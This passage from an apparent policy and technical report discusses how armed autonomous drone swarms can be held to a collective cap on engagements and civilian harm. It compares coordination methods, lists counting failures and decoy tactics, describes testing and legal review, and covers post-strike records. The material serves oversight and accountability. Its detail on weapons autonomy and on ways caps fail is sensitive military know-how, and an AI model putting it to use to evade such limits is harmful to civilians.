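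*Price-based optimisation* uses an artificial price to influence each drone's decisions. The price rises when the group uses more than its limit and falls when it uses less, and a higher price makes each drone use less. Cerviño, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Constrained Learning for Decentralized Multi-Objective Coverage Control*, apply this to robots that monitor several things at once, such as different hazards in a wildfire. In simplified form, the price changes at the end of each period by the rule

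new price = max(0, old price + step × (average use − limit)).

The robots can exceed the limit during a period, because the price responds only afterwards. Suppose a swarm with a limit of four engagements an hour makes eight in the first hour, then none in the second because the price has risen. The average is four, but people in the district have lived through eight strikes in one hour. For the cap of 12, the price would respond too late, after the thirteenth engagement had happened. At best, the method therefore meets a limit on average over time. This is more useful for monitoring, where good coverage later can partly make up for poor coverage now.

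A penalty can also rise before the group reaches its limit. In *A decentralized algorithm for control of autonomous agents coupled by feasibility constraints*, Rosolia, Braghin and colleagues (2017) use a penalty that increases as vehicles get closer to each other. They tested it on simulated cars, including one at 30 metres per second overtaking another at 24. The design aims to keep the cars apart throughout, but it requires every vehicle to send its plan to all the others at each step and assumes that no message is late or missing. A swarm with such reliable links could use a ledger instead, which is simpler and exact.

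### Limits that hold only on average

*Probabilistic density control* limits how many drones are likely to be in each area. Every drone carries a table of probabilities for moving from one area to another. If *x*(*t*) lists the share of drones expected in each area at time *t*, and *M* is the table, then

*x*(*t* + 1) = *M* × *x*(*t*).

Planners choose the table *M* so that no area's expected share of the swarm ever exceeds its limit. *Decentralized probabilistic density control of autonomous swarms with safety constraints* (Demir, Eren and Açıkmeşe, 2015) describes two versions. In the first, planners calculate the table beforehand, and the drones need no information about how the swarm is distributed. In the second, the drones jointly estimate the swarm's current density and keep updating the table. The method can also limit how quickly drones flow between areas.

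*Safe Markov Chains for Density Control of ON/OFF Agents with Observed Transitions* (Demirer, El Chamie and Açıkmeşe, 2016) later simulated 3,000 agents moving through eight areas. Three areas became too crowded without the density limits. Adding the limits prevented this, but the agents took longer to reach their final distribution.

The method limits the expected number of agents in an area, and in a swarm of 3,000 the actual number stays close to the expected one. If an area should hold 12 per cent of them, the expected number is 360, with a typical variation of about 18 if the agents move independently. For 40 drones, the expected number is 4.8 and the typical variation is about 2, over 40 per cent of the expected number. If each of the 40 has a 10 per cent chance of being in a cell, the expected number there is four, but the chance that more than four are there at a given moment is about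 37 per cent.

Limiting the number of drones in a cell is also different from limiting engagements there. Four drones could fire and leave, and four others could arrive and fire within the same hour. *It Is Much Safer to Be Sparse than Connected* (Niu and Notomista, 2026) continues this line of work with a method for controlling a swarm's spatial density, but it also deals only with where robots are and doesn't track what they have done.

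Fu and Dubey (2026), in *Policy Synthesis for Finite Populations of MDP Agents*, measured how often groups break limits that they meet on average. In one simulation, agents had to cross a wall through three openings, and the limit was 30 per cent of them in the same opening at once. In another, the limit was half of a fleet of electric cars fast-charging at the same time. Each result comes from 500 trials.

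| Limit and group size | Violations when only the average meets the limit | Violations with a safety margin |
|---|---|---|
| Openings, 20 agents | 39% | 12% |
| Openings, 50 agents | 44% | 8% |
| Openings, 100 agents | 47% | 12% |
| Charging, 50 cars | 49% | 6% |
| Charging, 100 cars | 52% | 8% |
| Charging, 200 cars | 51% | 7% |

Without a margin, the best plan puts the average exactly at the limit, so random variation takes the group over it about half the time, whatever the group's size. Fu and Dubey's margin depends on the size of that variation, which shrinks in proportion to 1/√*N* for a group of *N*. With 100 cars, the margin lowered the average share of cars fast-charging from 50 to about 42 per cent.

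The remaining violations were within Fu and Dubey's targets, which allowed violation rates of up to 40 per cent for the openings and 30 per cent for charging. A commander would presumably want a much lower rate for a limit on civilian harm. Their margin is

√((1 − *δ*) ÷ *δ*) × standard deviation,

where *δ* is the accepted chance of a violation. At 1 per cent, the average has to be almost ten standard deviations below the limit. If each of the 40 drones fired independently with the same probability, this would reduce the average under the cap of 12 to about 1.2 engagements, compared with the 6.6 that the exact calculation for random firing allowed. The formula is so cautious because it works for any pattern of random variation.

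Approximate totals can still help a swarm decide where to send drones or unused permits, as long as a ledger or a permit controls every engagement. A wrong estimate then wastes capacity but doesn't make the swarm exceed its limit.

The guarantees below assume that the drones' software follows the rules and that their records survive a restart.

| Method | Does the limit hold? | Communication needed | When links fail |
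|---|---|---|---|
| Fire if the last known count is below 12 | No, unreported engagements can take the total over | Reports from all drones | Each group can use up the rest of the cap |
| Stop early to allow for late reports | Always, if unreported engagements never exceed the margin | Reports within a known delay | The guarantee fails unless drones also stop when reports are late |
| Ledger with reservations | Always | A request and a reply before each engagement | Drones that can't reach the ledger hold fire |
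| One count-keeper per cell, each with a share of the cap | Always, if replacements wait and don't reuse old shares | A link to the local keeper | Cells whose keeper is out of reach stop, and others continue |
| Transferable permits | Always | None to use a permit, one delivered message to transfer it | Each group uses the permits it holds |
| Majority rule | Always | Contact among at least 21 of the 40 drones | At most one group continues |
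| Gossip | No, the count becomes correct only eventually | Repeated contact between neighbours | Groups have different counts, usually too low |
| Price-based optimisation | Over time at best, when the price responds only to past use | Regular updates on the group's use | Drones act on an old price |
| Probabilistic density control | On average, and only for where drones are | None with a fixed table, density estimates with a changing one | A fixed table still works, but a changing one relies on old estimates |

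## Checking that the limit holds, and how it fails

A reviewer deciding whether to accept a swarm needs evidence that the software follows its rules and keeps its records through a restart, because the guarantees above assume both. The reviewer also needs to know whether each fault would make the swarm stop early and leave valid targets alone, or exceed the limit and expose civilians to more harm than the commander accepted.

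### How the count goes wrong

| Failure | Cause | Sign in the logs | Which way it errs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unreported engagement | The link drops a report, or the drone crashes before sending it | A gap in the drone's numbered messages, or a permit with no final entry | Too much harm if other drones rely on the known count, too little force if the ledger writes the place off |
| Engagement counted twice | The drone repeats a report and the ledger treats it as new | More engagements than the drone had munitions | Too little force |
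| Drone lost with unspent allowance | A crash or enemy fire | A permit with no final entry | Too little force, unless someone reissues the permit |
| Restarted drone forgets what it spent | The drone kept its balance only in temporary memory | A balance that rises without a transfer, or message numbers that start again | Too much harm |
| Position error charges the wrong cell | Jammed or falsified satellite navigation, or a misaligned map | A logged position that doesn't match the drone's camera images | Both, because one cell closes early and another gets too many strikes |
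| Two units with separate budgets in one district | Two orders and no shared total | None in either unit's log | Too much harm |

An unreported engagement and a lost drone can leave the same trace, so the ledger has to count the permit as used in both cases.

Counting an engagement twice only stops the swarm early, but removing duplicates carelessly can let it exceed its limit. Suppose two drones strike the same launcher ten seconds apart, and the software merges their reports because they give nearly the same place and time. The count is then one too low, and a swarm limited to twelve engagements can make a thirteenth. Software should merge reports only if they carry the same request number.

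A restart can break the limit even if each drone carries only one munition and can't fire twice, because a cell's count-keeper can also lose its count. If it approves the cell's three engagements for the hour, restarts with a full balance and approves three more, the cell gets six in that hour and the swarm's total can reach 15.

For position errors, the safe rule is to charge an engagement to every cell the target might be in. If the error can be up to 200 metres and the four cells are one-kilometre squares that meet at a point, the share of the district close enough to a boundary to count in more than one cell is

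1 − 0.8² = 36 per cent.

So the rule costs a good deal of capacity, and better navigation would recover some of it.

The hardest failure to find occurs when two units operate in the same district with separate budgets, because nothing has malfunctioned. Two swarms that each stay within a harm budget of 3 can together cause an expected harm of 6, and only someone who combines their logs can see this. A reviewer should therefore find out who else will operate in the district and which headquarters divided the total between them.

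### Decoys that use up the limit

An enemy who knows or guesses that a swarm has a cap can try to exhaust it with decoys, such as dummy launchers or false radar signals. Suppose a district contains 12 real launchers and 36 decoys that the drones can't tell apart from them. If the swarm picks among them at random, its twelve engagements hit an average of

12 × 12 ÷ 48 = 3 real launchers.

The other nine strikes achieve nothing, and the remaining nine launchers are safe from the swarm.

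Removing the cap would be a poor answer. All 40 drones could fire, hitting ten launchers and 30 decoys on average. At an expected harm of 0.25 per strike, the total would be 10 expected civilian casualties, 7.5 of them from strikes on decoys. With the cap, the total is 3. The military hits seven fewer launchers with the cap in this example, but the cap limits how much harm the enemy's deception can cause.

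Decoys near homes use up the harm budget. Striking six of them, with an expected harm of 0.5 each, exhausts a budget of 3 and puts the people living there at risk for no military gain. The law of war permits decoys in general, but it requires each side to take feasible precautions to protect the civilians under its own control from attacks. Putting decoys among houses is hard to reconcile with that duty.

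The commander can limit the waste by releasing strike permits in stages. The drones might start with four permits, and people would study images of what those strikes hit before releasing more. If three of the four targets were decoys, each further strike offers about a quarter of the advantage that planners assumed, so strikes that looked proportionate before launch may no longer be. But a swarm that loses contact after the first stage has to stop at four strikes.

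A strike on a decoy should still count against the limit. The munition exploded near whoever was there, and if such strikes didn't count, the swarm could fire at decoys without end. An enemy can also attack the ledger by sending false requests that reserve places, or by jamming the drones' replies so that the ledger counts places as used. Digital signatures, which prove who sent a message, stop the false requests but not the jamming, though the jamming leads to too little force rather than too much.

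Reviewers have reason to test whether the limit holds under deception. The ICRC holds that users must understand how an autonomous weapon reacts to spoofing and other deception before they can judge an attack that uses it. The scenarios in Persi Paoli and colleagues' work include decoy radar emitters in a city, decoy bunkers and a drone formation that may contain decoys.

### When the cap stops a force that needs to act

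The main military objection to a hard cap is that holding fire is not always safer for civilians, and this objection is fair. Suppose the swarm makes its twelfth and last permitted engagement at 14:00, and ten minutes later another launcher starts firing rockets at a town. An armed drone is overhead, but the cap forbids it to fire. People in the town may die because someone set the cap before anyone knew about this launcher.

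The cap applies to the swarm, not the whole force, which partly answers the objection. If the district budget has room, a crewed aircraft or an artillery unit may be able to engage the launcher, and a person would judge that strike.

The commander can also keep part of the cap, say three of the twelve engagements, as a reserve for emergencies. The order should define an emergency narrowly, for example as an enemy weapon firing at people. An unused reserve should lapse when the mission ends, so that nobody treats it as a quota.

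If the reserve runs out, a named person authorized to raise the limit can do so on the record. The order should also name a deputy, and planners should measure how long a decision takes. If it takes twenty minutes and launchers usually leave after ten, this authority will rarely help and the reserve has to be larger.

The message that raises the limit needs some care:

- It should state the new total, not the increase. If a ledger receives "add 2" twice because the sender repeated it, the cap becomes 16. If it receives "the total is now 14" twice, the cap is 14.
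- It should carry a number, so that an old message that arrives late can't undo a newer one that lowered the limit.
- It should cover every limit that the extra strikes affect. Twelve strikes at 0.25 have already used the harm budget, so two more at the same level need a budget of 3.5.
- It should expire, perhaps after thirty minutes, and the log should keep the name, the time, the reason and the new estimate of harm.

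In a swarm that uses permits instead of a ledger, the same decision means issuing two new numbered permits, each to one drone.

The software must not be able to make this decision. One measure in the December 2025 draft by CCW GGE LAWS (2025), the UN expert group on autonomous weapons, would have states ensure that a system cannot significantly change its mission parameters without human intervention. A cap on engagements is a mission parameter, at least in the ordinary sense.

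A drone that is out of contact can't receive part of the reserve or a higher limit, and letting it decide for itself what counts as an emergency would bring back the problem the limit was meant to solve. A jammed swarm may therefore be unable to respond to an emergency once it reaches its limit, and the commander has to accept that risk before launch. Frequent increases are also a warning sign. If the named person has raised the limit in six of the last ten missions, either the limit doesn't fit the missions or that person approves every request.

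### How to test a limit

A test of a collective limit has four parts.

1. **State the limit as a condition that must never be false.** For the cap, the condition is that the number of munitions released is at most 12 at every moment of every run. The simulator should count releases itself and not read the number from the swarm's ledger, because the ledger is one of the things on trial.
2. **Cut links and remove drones.** Testers break the swarm into groups, delay and repeat messages, restart computers and destroy drones, including the ones that keep the count.
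3. **Search for the worst order of events.** An engagement through a ledger has four steps: request, approval, release and report. Two drones can go through these steps in 70 different orders, three drones in 34,650 and six in about 3.2 quadrillion. Software can check every order for two or three drones. For 40 drones, testers have to rely on a proof or on a search that concentrates on dangerous moments.
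4. **Compare logged with observed engagements.** In a trial with dummy munitions on a test range, people or cameras count the releases independently. Any difference from the logs is a failure, even if the total stayed below 12.

The tests also have to record how often drones held fire when the cap would have allowed them to fire, because a swarm that never fires would pass every test of the cap but be useless to buyers.

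### One test on the invented mission

This example uses the version of the swarm in which all 40 drones are armed and share 12 transferable permits. The programmers' one mistake is that a drone saves its new balance just after it releases its munition, not before. The swarm has made 11 engagements, and drone 1 holds the last permit. The testers restart drone 1 between the release and the save.

| Event | Munitions released | Engagements in the logs |
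|---|---|---|
| Start | 11 | 11 |
| Drone 1 fires | 12 | 11 |
| Drone 1 restarts before saving, and still shows one permit | 12 | 11 |
| Drone 1 has no munition left, so it passes the permit to drone 2 | 12 | 11 |
| Drone 2 fires and saves its balance | 13 | 12 |

The swarm has exceeded its cap, but its logs record exactly 12 engagements and a proper transfer, so a reviewer who looked only at the logs would pass it. The simulator's count reveals the fault. Inspecting drone 1 would too, because its rack is empty but it has no record of firing.

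Saving the deduction first, as the rule for allowances requires, fixes this. If drone 1 restarts at the same moment as before, it comes back with no permit, and the total stays at 12.

Random testing would probably have missed this. Suppose the gap between release and save lasts 50 milliseconds and the mission lasts two hours. A restart at a random moment falls into that gap about once in

7,200 ÷ 0.05 = 144,000 restarts.

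A directed search places a restart between each step and the next, and finds the fault almost at once. A reviewer should also ask to see the test catch a fault that someone has put in on purpose, as Zhu and Wang did with their budget software, because a test that has never caught a fault may not be able to catch one.

### What a number of clean runs shows

Suppose each simulated mission breaks the limit with probability *p*, independently of the others. The chance that *n* missions all pass is

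(1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If the failure rate *p* is 3/*n*, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* runs is close to *e*⁻³, or about 5 per cent. A higher rate would make that chance smaller, so after *n* runs without a failure, testers can say with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is no higher than about 3/*n*.

| Clean runs | Failure rate they leave possible |
|---|---|
| 30 | up to about 10% |
| 300 | up to about 1% |
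| 3,000 | up to about 0.1% |
| 30,000 | up to about 0.01% |

Three hundred clean runs are still consistent with a failure rate of about 1 per cent, and a swarm that fails that often has about a 63 per cent chance of at least one breach in a hundred missions. If one of the 300 runs fails, the upper bound on the failure rate rises to about 4.7/*n*, or 1.6 per cent. If the programmers then repair the fault, the testers must start counting from zero, because the software has changed.

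The rule holds only for runs that are independent and resemble real missions. Running one scenario 3,000 times with the same random numbers counts as one run. Runs without jamming are little evidence of how a jammed swarm will behave. If the simulator and the drones use the same population table, every simulated run can stay within the harm budget even when the table is wrong by a factor of three.

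A restart in exactly the wrong 50 milliseconds very rarely happens by accident, but an enemy who found a way to trigger one could do so in every mission. For faults in the logic, a reviewer should therefore want a proof or an exhaustive search of a small model, and should treat even one violation as grounds for rejection until someone has explained and repaired it. Clean runs are better evidence about things that vary by chance, such as faulty hardware and lost messages. A proof covers every order of events, but only in the model, so the reviewer also needs tests on real drones to check that they behave as the model does.

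### What legal reviews and the UN scenarios cover

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires states that have joined it to review whether international law would prohibit the use of any new weapon in some or all circumstances. According to the ICRC, the reviewer must be satisfied that an autonomous weapon is lawful in its normal or expected circumstances and manner of use. To judge this, the reviewer must be able to understand, predict and explain how the weapon operates.

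The cap can be part of those expected circumstances. If a reviewer approved a swarm on the assumption that it would make at most 12 engagements, that approval gives little reason to approve the same swarm with a cap of 40. The ICRC holds that states must review a weapon again when a modification changes its function or effects. Updating how drones transfer permits would seem to require a new review, even if the drones and munitions stay the same.

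The Lieber Institute article argues that the review should cover the rule a swarm uses to combine its members' readings into one decision, because designers fix that rule long before launch. The reviewer should be able to identify where human judgement enters in each mode of operation. For a collective limit, the reviewer needs separate answers for a swarm in full contact, a swarm that has split and a single drone on its own. The article also warns that if one lead drone coordinates the rest, anyone who misleads it misleads the whole swarm. A count-keeper creates the same risk for its cell.

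Not every swarm will get such a review. One speaker in the UN expert group said that some states outside the protocol have effective review procedures while some states inside it have none, according to the UN's transcript. The ICRC regards reviews as essential but not as a substitute for agreed international limits.

UNIDIR's 2026 compendium of scenarios, by Persi Paoli and colleagues, can support national reviews. The institute's *Navigating international humanitarian law in the age of autonomy*, which introduces the compendium, describes it as a set of 43 scenarios on land, at sea and in the air, each with its own list of legal questions. Users draw their own legal conclusions.

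Several of the scenarios involve scale. In one, a formation of fast drones approaches an airbase, and users have to consider whether the whole formation is one military objective or only parts of it are, and what advantage they would gain by attacking all or some of it. In another, a force plans to strike troops, vehicles and artillery spread along 30 to 40 kilometres of border, with farming villages among them. The questions for this scenario include whether the proportionality judgement remains valid "immediately prior to each strike". They do not include how much harm all the strikes may cause together, although that total could grow in a mission with so many dispersed targets.

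A reviewer can add the question, because the compendium's guide lets users change a scenario as long as they label the change. It also lets them work backwards from an intended use to the technical features a weapon would need. For the border scenario, a reviewer could add a cap of 12, remove the radio link halfway through and work out what each drone would do next. Each scenario also has favourable, adverse and uncertain versions of conditions such as electronic interference and civilian presence, which reviewers can use as settings for the simulated runs.

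### Records for counting the harm afterwards

To check a limit after a mission, investigators need a log entry for every engagement that gives its request number, time, target position, the cells charged, the estimated harm before rounding, the version of the population table, and the balance before and after. The Lieber Institute article adds details needed to reconstruct the decision, namely whether the sensors agreed, what probability the system assigned to its identification, what that probability was based on, and whether it fluctuated. The drones should also log each time the limit made them hold fire, because otherwise nobody can tell later which attacks the limit prevented.

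Many attack drones destroy themselves and their records when they strike. Such a drone should send a copy of its entry to another drone or to headquarters before it releases or detonates its munition. If it has no link, the list of permits issued at launch may be the only record left.

A tamper-evident log shows whether entries have been changed since they were recorded. In one common design, each entry contains a code calculated from the entry before it, so if someone alters an entry, the code in the next one no longer matches. But an unaltered log can still contain false information. The Lieber Institute article describes an enemy who gradually distorts a swarm's picture of its surroundings over weeks. The records stay consistent with each other, so investigators need evidence from outside the swarm.

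Counting munitions provides the simplest such evidence. Suppose 40 drones take off with one munition each, and 26 return with theirs. The logs confirm that 11 of the other 14 drones engaged a target, but the remaining three vanished without a final log entry. The total is therefore between 11 and 14 engagements, and nobody can certify that the cap of 12 held. If only one of those three drones had a permit and the permit software worked, the total was at most 12. But the investigators can't assume the software worked, because that is what they are trying to check, so they would have to look for the wreckage or for signs of a strike.

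To find out who was hurt, investigators need images from before and after each strike, hospital records, site visits and a way for residents to report deaths, because munition counts don't show this. The disarmament group Article 36's *Baseline study for the second military workshop on EWIPA declaration* (2026), on explosive weapons in populated areas (EWIPA), treats armed forces' tracking of civilian harm as a separate subject from assessing what weapons do. A harm budget needs weapons assessments to estimate the harm and tracking to check whether those estimates were right.

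One mission seldom shows whether the estimates of harm were correct. Suppose they added up to three expected deaths and investigators find nine. If the estimates were correct and each death were a separate event, nine or more deaths would occur only about 0.4 per cent of the time, so planners would have good reason to distrust the estimates. But if people typically die in groups of three, because families shelter together, the figure is about 8 per cent, and the nine deaths could be bad luck. Planners therefore have to pool the results of many missions, which they can do only if every unit in the district keeps its records in the same form.
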